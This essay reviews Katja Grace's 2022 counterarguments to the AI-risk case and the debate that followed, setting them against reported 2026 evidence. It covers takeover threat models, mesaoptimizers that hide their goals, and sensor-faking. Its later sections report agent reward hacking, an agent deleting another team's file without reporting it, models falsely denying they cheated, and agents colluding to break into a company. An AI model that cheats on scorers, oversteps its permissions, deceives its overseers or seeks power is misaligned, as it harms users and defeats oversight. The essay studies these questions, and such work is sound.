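Unprecedented results require new methods almost by definition, but it doesn't follow that most new methods are dangerous. Mathematics is a counterexample. Alpöge used Claude models to produce the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof doesn't require seizing resources or deceiving anyone. The claim that most new methods are dangerous is more plausible for an objective like preventing all diseases, which a system can't achieve without laboratories, money and the cooperation of many people.

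Jenner and Treutlein also answered the point about customers, agreeing that people mostly won't build systems they know will turn out badly. But they argued that people may fail to notice that outcomes are getting worse, or safety methods may work up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly. Either way, developers would lose the chance to learn from their mistakes. Grace's argument works only if smaller problems come first and somebody recognises them.

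Another reader, who answered the list point by point, accepted that early AI systems might be weak pseudo-agents but expected more coherent systems to replace them. This reader argued that an AI that can rewrite itself will keep doing so until it sees nothing left to fix, and that by then it will look coherent to humans too, because it will be smarter than they are. On this view, Grace's fruit example is only one step in a long series. The reply depends on an intelligence explosion, because the reader allowed that trust and reliability may matter more than coherence if many pseudo-agents instead build the next generation together.

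A simpler worry is that one AI system that aims to control everything could be dangerous even if the others are harmless. A commenter wrote that somebody is more likely to build such a system as more groups build advanced AI. The harmless systems would then have to stop it, but if they are harmless because they don't make ruthless long-term plans, they may be poor at anticipating a system that does.

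These replies answer Grace's objection about definitions better than her objection about quantities, because none of them gives the numbers she asked for. Jenner and Treutlein believed that the objectives needed to make the world permanently safe from AI are hard enough to be dangerous, but they acknowledged that this belief rested on "fuzzy intuitions" rather than a quantitative argument.

### How close is close enough

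Grace first objects to the second claim by pointing out that people's values differ. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people. Even one person might reach different values after long reflection, depending on how the reflection went. Incentives can also make agents with a wider range of values behave acceptably. For example, most especially cruel people do nothing too terrible because it isn't in their interest. Grace expects this wider range to shrink as AI becomes more capable, but not to disappear.

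Anyone who argues that nobody can align AI perfectly (give it exactly the intended goals) therefore also has to say how large an error is tolerable and how large the error will be.

Grace called the size of the error *d* and considered two reasons it might be large. The first is that training uses a limited number of examples. The second is that training might produce what researchers call a misaligned mesaoptimizer, a system that acquires its own goal in training, understands its situation, and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act. Grace wrote that if the second problem is real, *d* could be almost anything. If developers avoid it, she thought *d* could be very small, because more data shrinks it and humans also seem to learn their values largely from examples.

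Jenner and Treutlein granted that small errors can be harmless, and they said exactly when. Let U(s) be the true value of a state of the world *s*, and let U′(s) be the value that the AI has learned to assign to it. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small number ε:

|U(s) − U′(s)| ≤ ε for every state s

Let s\* be the truly best state, and let s′ be the state the AI chooses because it has the highest U′. Then:

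U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s\*) − ε ≥ U(s\*) − 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the AI rated s′ at least as highly as s\*. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one.

For example, suppose values run from 0 to 100 and ε is 1. The best world is worth 90, but the AI rates it 89. Another world is worth 88.5, and the AI rates it 89.5. The AI picks the second world, and humanity loses 1.5 points, less than the maximum of 2.

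Another possible world is one in which the AI has taken control of every camera and sensor, so that everything looks perfect to the people watching. Its true value is 0, but the AI rates it 100. The AI picks this world, and humanity loses 90 points. A developer who measured only the AI's average error would see almost no warning. If the AI is off by 1 point in 999,999 other worlds and by 100 points in this one, its average error is about 1.0001 points.

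Jenner and Treutlein took the sensor example from a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. They considered it much more typical of the danger than an AI with a slightly different idea of justice. People can rate only what they see, so training on their ratings rewards whatever looks good to them. More data won't help if the same fake would fool every rater. They argued that even an AI that perfectly predicted people's judgments would be unsafe if it pursued whatever would get the most favorable judgments.

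Grace had written that she couldn't describe a utility function that was close enough to a human one to result from training but would still be disastrous. The sensor case is an example. Part of her objection still holds, because the bound confirms that goals don't have to be perfect. But the error has to be small in every state the AI can bring about, and a more capable AI can bring about more states, including ones nobody thought to test.

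The two researchers said less about mesaoptimizers. They noted that Grace gave no argument that mesaoptimizers won't arise, and they thought this kind of failure was likely without specific countermeasures, though they were unsure how hard those would be to find. Her guess that *d* is small holds only if someone solves the mesaoptimizer problem or it turns out not to exist.

### The dispute over faces

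In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. For example, an AI given every human value except boredom might fill the future with endless repeats of one perfect moment. Grace objected that this example removes a whole value, whereas a trained system is more likely to get every value slightly wrong.

Grace compared human values with faces, which are also fragile by Yudkowsky's standard because a face without a nose doesn't look human. Yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. She showed eight computer-generated faces, not specially selected, that all looked ordinary, though she recalled once seeing a face made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guessed that writing such a list had been closer to the plan in 2009, and that people had kept the conclusion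 about fragility after deep learning changed the method.

Soares was unimpressed and wrote, "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." He accepted that AI can learn what a face is, but thought that if asked for the most facelike thing possible, it would produce something that did not look much like a human face.

One commenter found Soares's challenge confused. An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The most probable list is all zeros, and the generator turns it into a normal face, which the commenter posted. By this reading, the challenge had already been met.

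The commenter leogao replied that the most typical face isn't the relevant one, because an AI that optimizes the world will look for the state that scores highest on its measure. In the same way, someone trying to write a really good essay wants the essay that scores highest for quality, rather than the most likely one. Some generators are trained alongside a second network that scores how real each picture looks, and another commenter predicted that the picture with the highest possible score would look weird and inhuman. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that it would not be a face. They added that a generator only has to imitate existing examples, while nobody has examples of superhuman performance for an AI to imitate.

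Alex Turner, another safety researcher, rejected the assumption that an agent looks for whatever most strongly activates its own concepts. He argued that people have some mental machinery for recognising a potential friend, but they don't search for whatever activates it most strongly. They care about having friends, and they would hardly think of tricking their own sense of friendship. Turner had also been drafting a post against the idea that any imperfection in an AI's values leads to ruin, since humans with different values mostly don't want to kill one another.

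Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez found a different weakness in the analogy when they discussed the post. They agreed that people can judge a picture of a face almost flawlessly but can't judge whether a complicated plan is good. An image generator's mistakes also do little harm, so its developers can find and fix them. Erdil thought the post's arguments were poor, although he was less worried about AI than Grace was, and Fernandez liked the section on values best.

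Erdil didn't think a low error rate would be reassuring once mistakes could do serious harm. A system that made an average of one catastrophic error per million decisions would have about a 63 percent chance of making at least one over a million decisions. Fernandez still thought such a system would be much better news than one whose every action served a terrible goal, which was what he had feared.

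Grace's analogy shows that machine learning can capture something nobody could write down, so the danger can't rest on the complexity of human values alone. Soares and leogao show that a concept can work well on ordinary cases and still be a bad thing to maximize. Turner shows that this matters only for a system that searches hard for high scores, so the dispute again depends on what kind of goal-directedness AI will have.

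His answer is less reassuring about training. Even if a finished AI never looks for ways to fool its own values, developers often train it by rewarding high scores, which favours any behaviour that earns them, honest or not. One commenter made this point about reinforcement learning, where the system that acts can learn to exploit the system that judges it.

### Goals that end soon

Grace's last objection to the second claim was that many goals don't reach far enough into the future to justify taking over the world. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time earning money to invest in better chess-playing. Humans plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so companies may have little reason to train AI with very distant goals. Short-term training might still produce long-term goals by accident, but she saw no clear reason to expect it.

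Jenner and Treutlein replied that a few years is already long enough. They thought a sufficiently capable AI could take over the world in less than a year, and that doing so might then be the most natural way to achieve a goal due in three years. Their reply depends on how easily AI could overpower humanity, because an AI with a three-year goal would have no reason to begin a takeover that would take decades.

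The reader who had raised self-modification thought short-sighted goals would not last. An AI that rewrites itself might strengthen whatever long-term tendencies it has, and something it first valued as a means to a short-term goal could become a goal in its own right. The reader thought short-sighted AI could be a useful safety tool if developers aimed for it, but would be surprised if they got it by luck.

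### AI agents in 2026

Grace ended each objection with a description of "what it might look like if this gap matters", which makes the list unusually easy to compare with later events. The comparison is only a rough test, because she was mostly describing a world with superhuman AI and wrote that "present systems aren't the concern".

In one description, most demand was for systems like GPT or DALL-E, the text and image generators of the time, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies that wanted to avoid building agents could easily do so. Many "vaguely agentic" systems existed, but they caused few problems.

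The prediction that goal-directed AI would be worth money has held up well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, describes autonomous agents that work together as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. But companies built these agents deliberately, so their popularity is no evidence that training produces agents by accident, or that incoherent systems make themselves coherent.

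The scenario Grace used to illustrate her objection about definitions has held up better. In it, AI systems make strategic plans and try to make money in the stock market or keep Walmart profitable, with no perceptible desire to reorganize the universe around those goals. An agent that spends days on a software project can still fit this description, because it can carry out a long task without maximizing anything.

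She also wrote that such systems would "rarely do anything shocking". Reports from ordinary users are mostly consistent with this. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an online collection by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. About 79 percent describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 percent describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model sorted them, and the collection can't show how many uses went smoothly.

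Companies and safety testers have seen worse behavior from AI agents. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before attacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorized actions online.

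The Hugging Face agents were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Breaking in to get them is the kind of strange route that Jenner and Treutlein had in mind, though the agents' goal was much more modest than curing disease. It also shows that a goal limited to the current test can be enough to motivate a break-in, although a break-in is far less than taking over the world.

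### Cheating and "what we trained for"

In another of Grace's descriptions, developers train AI systems to care about what specific people care about, and as far as anyone can tell, "we basically get what we trained for."

The closest large body of evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which agents cheated while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results below come from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

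| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In an example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

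Grace meant that AI would care about what people care about. Agents like this one would fit her description perfectly if "what we trained for" meant a high score, but whoever asked for more space presumably didn't want a colleague's work deleted. The error also resembles the kind Jenner and Treutlein described, because the agent's idea of the task was right in most respects and badly wrong in one.

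The wide range of results is more favourable to Grace. If cheating were an unavoidable product of current training, no leading model could get down to 0.8 percent. Some developers have evidently found ways to remove most of it, at least in situations like those Gray Swan tests. Even at 0.8 percent, though, a company that gave such an agent 10,000 similar tasks a day would get about 80 cases of cheating.

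A low rate in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. On a different problem, with no teammates' solutions to copy, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing.

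These results don't fully support either side. A utility maximizer with a fixed goal wouldn't need to see a teammate cheat to discover that cheating works, so the agents look more like Grace's pseudo-agents, whose behaviour depends heavily on circumstances. But this dependence also makes it harder to know what developers have trained. An agent that behaves well alone may behave very differently in a group, and companies increasingly use agents in groups.

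Asking the agents is not a reliable check either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. These false denials weaken the phrase "as far as we can tell", on which Grace's description depends, though they don't show that a model has a secret long-term goal. A mesaoptimizer of the kind she described would have to hide far more than cheating on a task.

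None of this cheating came close to threatening anyone's existence. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that the same model may also cheat when more is at stake. An Anthropic study from August offers some evidence for a link. According to InternetUA, it found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Grace had expected errors in training to leave an AI's values slightly off, like a face with a nose a little too long, but in the Anthropic study, learning to cheat changed the models' behaviour well beyond the tasks on which they had learned it.

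## The 2022 arguments about AI power, and the replies

The third step of the basic case is that AI systems with bad goals could overpower people, which they would need to do to take the future away from humanity. Grace describes two ways this might happen. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, by inventing powerful technology or by improving itself until it could. Or it might gradually gain money and influence, because its greater intelligence would win it a growing share of both. She makes nine objections to this step and a tenth to the argument as a whole.

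### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace thinks humans owe their power to knowledge saved up by earlier people and to better ways of coordinating. Without these, she writes, human-level intelligence gets you "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She is disputing an argument that often opens introductions to AI risk, that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent still would dominate humans. To show the difference, she compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in present-day America who can order drinks and furniture from across the ocean. Bob's society coordinates through banks and the internet, while Alice's might have only an occasional meeting of several tribes.

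On this argument, an AI somewhat smarter than a person should not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI twice as smart as any human would get a larger share of the technology that everyone else can already buy, not technology that is twice as good.

Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating, so this objection makes their power depend on what society lets them do, without making them weaker overall. A person's influence depends heavily on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and AI systems may not have the same rights as people. If companies own the systems and sell their work, the companies get the income. A system that writes advertisements might slip in something that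 serves its own goals, but it would gain influence slowly that way.

Several readers replied that AI systems can form societies too. One expected there to be trillions of them eventually, and thought their ability to copy themselves was especially important. Another imagined a Manhattan Project in which everyone had the knowledge of von Neumann, Einstein and the best engineers. Copies of an AI could directly share what they learned, without having to talk, write and read as people do.

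This reply closes much of the gap in numbers. A hundred thousand copies would match the project's workforce, and if each worked ten times as fast as a person, ten thousand would be enough. But the project also needed uranium, factories and time for experiments, which copying a mind does not provide. The reply works best for tasks that consist mostly of thinking.

### Money, allies and IQ

Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and AI systems may start with little of any of these. Grace points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. People with an IQ of 130 earn more than people of average IQ, but only by very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year.

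One possible answer is that humans are all so similar in ability that we learn little by comparing them. Grace doubts this because of chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale. That range is wide even compared with the gap between amateur play and random moves, which is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points.

A commenter objected that chess ratings depend heavily on practice. In a paper the commenter cited, most measures of cognitive ability had a correlation of about 0.24 with chess performance, so each accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. The commenter also thought that skill in a particular field brings huge advantages. For example, elected representatives may be only slightly smarter than average, but they are probably vastly better at politics. This weakens Grace's evidence, because developers can train an AI directly in whichever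 skill matters, and IQ is a poor guide to how far that training could take it.

Grace's more general point is harder to answer. Suppose Charlotte is smarter than David, but David starts with more money and friends. The basic case assumes that Charlotte will eventually have more control, but Grace knows of no reason to expect this. In her scenario, AI systems own no property, cannot vote and are not paid, and almost everyone treats them with suspicion. But they are very persuasive, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly give them power.

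*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a point-by-point reply, describes what this scenario would require. Governments would have to stop AI systems from holding large fortunes and from using people as their agents. They would also need a way to tell whether an AI was blackmailing or persuading anyone powerful. Since many people would profit from cooperating with AI, the rules would need harsh enforcement worldwide. Grace suggests that a lack of rights might hold AI back by default, but keeping AI systems without rights could take a great deal of work.

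### Room above human level

An AI can far surpass humans at a task only if the task has what Grace calls headroom, meaning that much better performance is possible. No machine can win more often at tic-tac-toe than the best humans do. Forks are perhaps already 95 percent as good as they can be. AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. Grace guesses that a lot of headroom remains in the areas that matter, but in a contest each side's gains may cancel out. In one of her scenarios, the prosecutors and defense lawyers are all incredible AIs, and trials turn out much as they did before.

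Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that the danger requires room to improve on human performance in only some tasks. One of these is taking over the world, and they expected AI to become better at this than humans are at defending against it. They gave little argument for this because they guessed that most of their readers already agreed.

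Soares cited the ribosome, the machine inside cells that builds proteins, as an example of matter doing things that human engineers can't yet match. Soares took it as evidence that enough thinking could make such abilities achievable. But ribosomes came from evolution, which ran an immense number of trials, so they are good evidence that better technology is possible but weaker evidence that an AI could design it without years of laboratory work.

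### People with good tools

Grace also questions the comparison between an AI and an unaided human. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as AI agents, the agents may never have an overwhelming lead in important tasks.

Grace saw three advantages that agents might keep over people with AI tools. Some abilities may not be available as tools, an agent can fit every step of a task to the final goal, and using one's own mind is smoother than using a separate device. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than someone who has to get out a calculator, but the few extra seconds hardly matter for a large financial decision. Grace therefore expected agents to do best in fast-moving situations, and imagined that people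 with AI tools would still do most advanced science.

Turner doubted that people with AI tools could compete with AI agents, citing Amdahl's law from computing. Under this law, the part of a process that is not sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If a ten-hour task includes one hour of human judgment and AI does the rest instantly, the task still takes an hour, so it is only ten times as fast. An agent that also replaced the human hour would not have this limit. Turner added that companies would build agents even if people with tools could compete, because people like to do things that are impressive and push limits.

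The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reached a conclusion closer to Grace's. Van der Merwe and Stafforini summarized the argument in *Future Matters*, a newsletter about existential risk. Barak and Edelman thought the real contest would be between AI systems with long-term goals and humans helped by AI systems with short-term goals. They expected AI to surpass people by much more in short-term planning than in long-term planning, so humans with good short-term assistants might keep control. They therefore recommended that researchers develop AI for short-term tasks.

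Distrust might further reduce agents' advantage over people with tools. A misaligned system does a worse job, and even a well-aligned one is risky to employ if nobody can verify its values. Grace expected employers to prefer people with tools where trust matters and agents are only slightly better. A commenter replied that this protection ends once AI systems can run companies and need to trust only one another. Businesses have also been less cautious than her scenario suggests, and now use autonomous agents widely even though testers keep catching them cheating.

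### The cost of taking over

Grace argues that taking over the universe would in principle help her find good romance, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she never considers it. She thinks the same is true of nearly every human goal. A takeover may be easier for an AI, but it would have to be enormously easier to go from laughable to obviously the best plan. She imagines superintelligent systems trying to increase Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. In this scenario, people buy huge amounts from Amazon, and killing everyone never looks like a good way to sell more.

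Whether an AI has reason to attempt a takeover depends heavily on its goal. Suppose a successful takeover gives the AI everything it wants and a failed one gives it nothing. If the AI could get 90 percent of what it wants by lawful means, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. If it could get only 1 percent lawfully, a 2 percent chance is enough. An AI that wants to sell more goods is probably nearer the first case, while one that wants to fill the galaxy with something humans dislike is nearer the second.

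*Cruxes* accepts that most AI agents may have no reason to seize power, but argues that Grace's argument works only if this is true of every superintelligent one. That overstates what she needs, because the others might stop one that tried to seize power. A commenter on Grace's blog argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe by hacking a nuclear radar or by influencing one of the few world leaders who already have the weapons to kill most of humanity. This would be far easier than conquering the universe, but it would be a poor plan for any AI that depends on human power stations and factories.

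### How much AI, and how fast

Whether AI systems can take over also depends on how much thinking they do in total. They probably can't if all of them together are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably can if they are as capable as a million modern civilizations. Only part of their thinking will be goal-directed, and only part of the goal-directed thinking will serve the systems' own goals or a plan to gain power. Grace imagines that this dangerous part is tiny at first, and that several decades pass before AI does most of the world's thinking. By then, in her scenario, people have long experience of dealing with its attempts to gain power.

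One commenter believed the world already had far more than enough AI chips to run systems capable of overpowering humanity. If so, the limit is software, and the amount of AI thinking could grow quickly once the right program exists.

Another objection is about speed. Grace knows of no strong reason to expect AI capabilities to grow very fast at around human level, though she allows that such reasons might exist. The objection largely repeats AI Impacts' 2018 page on feedback loops and the gap between humans and apes.

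*Cruxes* replies that hardware improves only as fast as human engineers can think, so faster thinkers would change the trend. Its author thought that a model of the loop always produces either stagnation or an explosion, and never slightly faster growth. A standard equation shows what is right about this:

growth in capability per year = k × (capability)^p

Here k sets the speed, and p measures how strongly capability helps produce more capability. Capability grows by the same percentage every year only if p is exactly 1. If p is lower, the percentage falls over time, and if it is higher, the percentage keeps rising until growth becomes explosive. But if p is 1.1, capability has to rise tenfold before the growth rate goes up by even 26 percent, so progress could look ordinary for a long time. If p is 2, the same tenfold rise multiplies the growth rate by ten. The dispute is about the size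 of p, which neither Grace nor the reply estimates.

Grace's ninth objection is that "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" are vague, so the danger might disappear on closer inspection, as the predicted famines of the "population bomb" did. She gives this little weight because she guesses that the argument would still hold with clearer definitions. *Cruxes* points out that the logic behind the population bomb was sound. Either population growth had to slow, food production had to rise, or people would starve. The forecasters wrongly assumed that the first two would not happen.

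### A threshold that moves

Jenner and Treutlein didn't answer most of these objections one at a time. They thought Grace was asking whether AI slightly more capable than a person could defeat humanity, which they considered the wrong question. They argued that developers will keep building more capable systems because people want things that are hard to get. At some point, a system will be capable enough to overpower everyone, even if the first superhuman ones are not.

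A commenter answered that this holds only if the rest of the world doesn't change. Some future AI could take over the world of 2022, but by then people will know more about controlling AI and may have other AI systems to help them. The commenter compared this with soldiers. A trained man with a sword was only slightly stronger than a civilian, but weapons have improved enormously since, and someone could have predicted that a single soldier would eventually be able to conquer the world. A modern force could probably conquer the Inca Empire with far fewer than the 168 Spaniards who began its conquest in the 1530s. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Soldiers who want to seize a country have to persuade many others to join them, and their coups often fail because people planning a betrayal have trouble trusting one another.

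For AI, the equivalent question is whether the systems would join forces against humans. Erdil thought this would be much easier for them than for people, because two AI systems with different goals could build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of both, and then hand everything over to it. Fernandez replied that neural networks may understand themselves no better than humans understand them, in which case they would face the same alignment problem with their successor that people face with AI. Erdil suspected that the problem would be easier for AI systems, since they would know what process had created them and could repeat it.

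Some evidence suggests that current agents can act together in harmful ways. In Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied a teammate's successful cheat, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated and collaborated before the attack. Both groups cooperated without the elaborate agreements that Erdil and Fernandez discussed, though neither was trying to overthrow anyone.

One of the two researchers agreed that their response had not dealt well with the moving threshold, and offered further reasons for worry. AI may improve faster than people learn to manage it, and nobody knows how well one AI can supervise another. Humans might also lose control without an AI rebellion. They could still own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it, perhaps without noticing. Kulveit's group later developed a similar argument at length.

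The commenter wasn't sure that this would be worse than the present. People already deal with corporations and states that are smarter than any individual, and clever marketing sometimes gets them to buy useless things. Yet people are much better off than in the Stone Age, when they had more direct control over their lives. The researcher answered that the trend could reverse. Companies that pursue sales may serve customers well up to a point, but superhuman advertising might do customers lasting damage. Both agreed that a great deal could be lost even if nobody died, which could still count as an existential catastrophe.

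### Corporations

Grace's tenth argument restates the basic case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from human ones, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goal. They also seek power and can do far more than any individual. The same reasoning implies that corporations will take the future away from humanity. They cause real problems, but people and governments mostly keep those under control. Grace says that if some feature of corporations makes them safer than AI, the argument for AI risk has to include it.

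Readers suggested several such features. Jenner and Treutlein wrote that a corporation contains only a small part of humanity, that its members only partly share its goals, and that it loses a lot to poor coordination. Soares said that humans can't combine into a superintelligent company, but that if they could, the company would indeed need the right values. Erdil argued that internal disorder keeps companies from really maximizing profit, and that ten perfectly coordinated countries would be quite dangerous. Another reader noted that employees can refuse to take part in something terrible, and that large conspiracies tend to leak.

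These answers are good, and they do what Grace asked. Her statement of the basic case omits the claims that AI systems can multiply, coordinate closely and act without human staff. With those claims added, the case no longer implies that corporations pose the same danger. But it then depends on AI systems being good at coordinating, a point on which Erdil and Fernandez disagreed.

In another reply, a commenter cited corporations as evidence for the danger. Companies are building AI faster than anyone else, and the commenter thought their goals conflict with the long-term future of life. The commenter wrote that someone who warned against corporations five hundred years ago would now seem to have been right. This argument assumes that AI will turn out badly, which is the question in dispute. It is more useful as a warning that a kind of organization can be manageable for centuries and then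 build something unmanageable.

### Whether slow progress is safe

Many of Grace's objections, if correct, mean that an AI takeover would come later but still be possible, as she acknowledges in places. In one scenario she describes, AI systems gain little power at first but might still take over in the long run if nothing else changes. The value of these objections therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time.

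Several readers identified takeoff speed as the central disagreement. *Cruxes* concludes that most of the gaps matter only if there is no intelligence explosion. One researcher thought Grace had argued well that things would go well if takeoff was slow, but that Jenner and Treutlein had read her as arguing that things would go well if AI never became dangerously capable. One of the two replied that they had seen no argument in her post that a slow takeoff would be safe. They thought slow progress would not prevent the failures they feared most, such as AI that deceives its developers or learns to look good instead of being good. Another commenter wasn't confident that a slow takeoff would be less risky than a fast one.

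Grace's brief reason is that a long period with only a little advanced AI would probably prevent immediate disaster and would give people practice at stopping attempts to gain power. That practice would help most against failures that people can see. If the main danger is an AI that hides its goals until it can win, years of apparently good behaviour might make people less careful. The commenter who raised the moving threshold doubted that takeoff would last less than six months, but worried that several years of clear warning might not be enough for society to adapt.

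When van der Merwe and Stafforini asked Grace which of her gaps mattered most, she said she had heard no decisive argument on any of them.

### AI research in 2026

Two of Grace's scenarios concern research, where there is now a lot of evidence. In one, people using AI tools do most advanced science. In the other, AI contributes to AI research to a familiar extent and does not, for example, produce superintelligence within minutes.

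Mathematics only partly fits the first scenario. People still choose many of the questions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Alpöge was working with Claude models when he proved the Riemann hypothesis. But Grace distinguished tools from agents by whether the user or the system works out how to reach the objective, and nobody could have planned thousands of proofs in advance. The model had to work out most of them itself, so it is closer to what she calls an agent.

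Grace had already noted in a footnote that mathematics might be an exception to her argument about societies. If several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one has passed all of society, even if it is only slightly better than the best person. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was such a problem. djbinder's count of famous problems also supports this exception.

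These successes have not given the systems any obvious power. The companies own the models and get the credit and the income, as in Grace's scenario about AI without rights. Mathematics is also an unusually safe field in which to use an untrustworthy system, because a computer can check a proof whatever its author's motives. There is no such check for a plan for a new drug or a military campaign, so the record in mathematics is weak evidence of whether people will hand over work to AI that they can't verify.

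The evidence on AI research is more mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so it could be well off.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what such a share might mean. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed:

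1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Research would go about 35 percent faster. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude may also help with work that people lead or do work that nobody would otherwise have done. A gain of this size would be similar to those from earlier research tools. But the speedup given by the formula rises steeply as the human share of the work shrinks, and it reaches tenfold when that share falls to 10 percent.

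The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is much less familiar, and far quicker than the decades Grace imagined AI would need to do most of the world's thinking, although one AI company is hardly typical of the world. Her remark about minutes has held up so far. If research is speeding up, the models would eventually have to improve faster too, and the evidence for that is ambiguous. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, but that was before Claude led even 1 percent of the work.

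Most of the other scenarios remain untested because they describe AI that is superhuman in every area. Nobody has seen such a system weigh a takeover against lawful work, or compete for power over many years with people who have good tools. Nor does anyone know how far AI could surpass humans at persuasion or war. No AI has seized power as of December 2026, but this does not favour Grace over her critics, since Jenner and Treutlein also expected the danger to begin only when a system became capable enough to win.

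## Where the 2022 catalogue was read, promoted or left unanswered

The copy of Grace's list on AI Impacts' site is dated August 31, 2022. Grace posted it on LessWrong on October 14 and on the Effective Altruism Forum the same week. She told readers that she was trying out the arguments on them before writing permanent pages for AI Impacts.

### An editor who disagreed

GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the post as the second-highest-scoring of October 2022. In April 2025, it ranked 20th among the site's posts from 2022. By September 2026 it had 379 points and 126 comments, only eight points and two comments more than in April 2025, so nearly all the discussion had happened before the earlier date. Points are a loose measure of approval because the votes of established members count for more.

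On November 4, Oliver Habryka, one of LessWrong's editors, promoted the post to the site's curated selection. Habryka disagreed with most of Grace's arguments, or at least thought they left out major considerations already discussed on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. But taking each argument seriously had helped Habryka work out a more detailed view of the risk. The promotion is good evidence that the forum's editors were willing to publicise dissent, but not that they were persuaded by it.

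LessWrong members also hold an annual review, in which they vote on which posts from an earlier year were good, important or extremely important. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks Grace's list 18th of the 168 posts that reached the final vote, out of 5,330 posted that year, and reports that 333 people voted. This ranking is a better sign of lasting value than the points, since a post can be popular for a week and then fade. For example, a summary of what DeepMind's safety team thought of Yudkowsky's arguments has slightly more points than Grace's list but finished 116th.

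The catalogue's only reviewer called it "one of the most comprehensive and clear resources" on objections to arguments for existential risk, and had referred other people to it several times. The reviewer found the objections about goal-directedness and the outline of the basic case most useful, so some of the praise was for Grace's statement of the argument she was criticising.

### Beyond LessWrong

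The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*. Two weekly digests linked to it, as did a thread collecting questions for Ajeya Cotra and a further-reading list on AI risk. The reading list dates from July 2022, so its maintainer must have added Grace's post later.

The comments there show how easily a list this long leads readers into separate side discussions. One commenter was less worried than most of the community because computer hardware might stop improving, a reason Grace had only partly covered. The replies turned to whether brains work in parallel, then to whether a brain gets more of its information from genes or from experience, and by the end of the thread nobody was discussing AI risk. Someone else replied to Grace in a separate post, which got 11 points, about whether governments are more dangerous than corporations.

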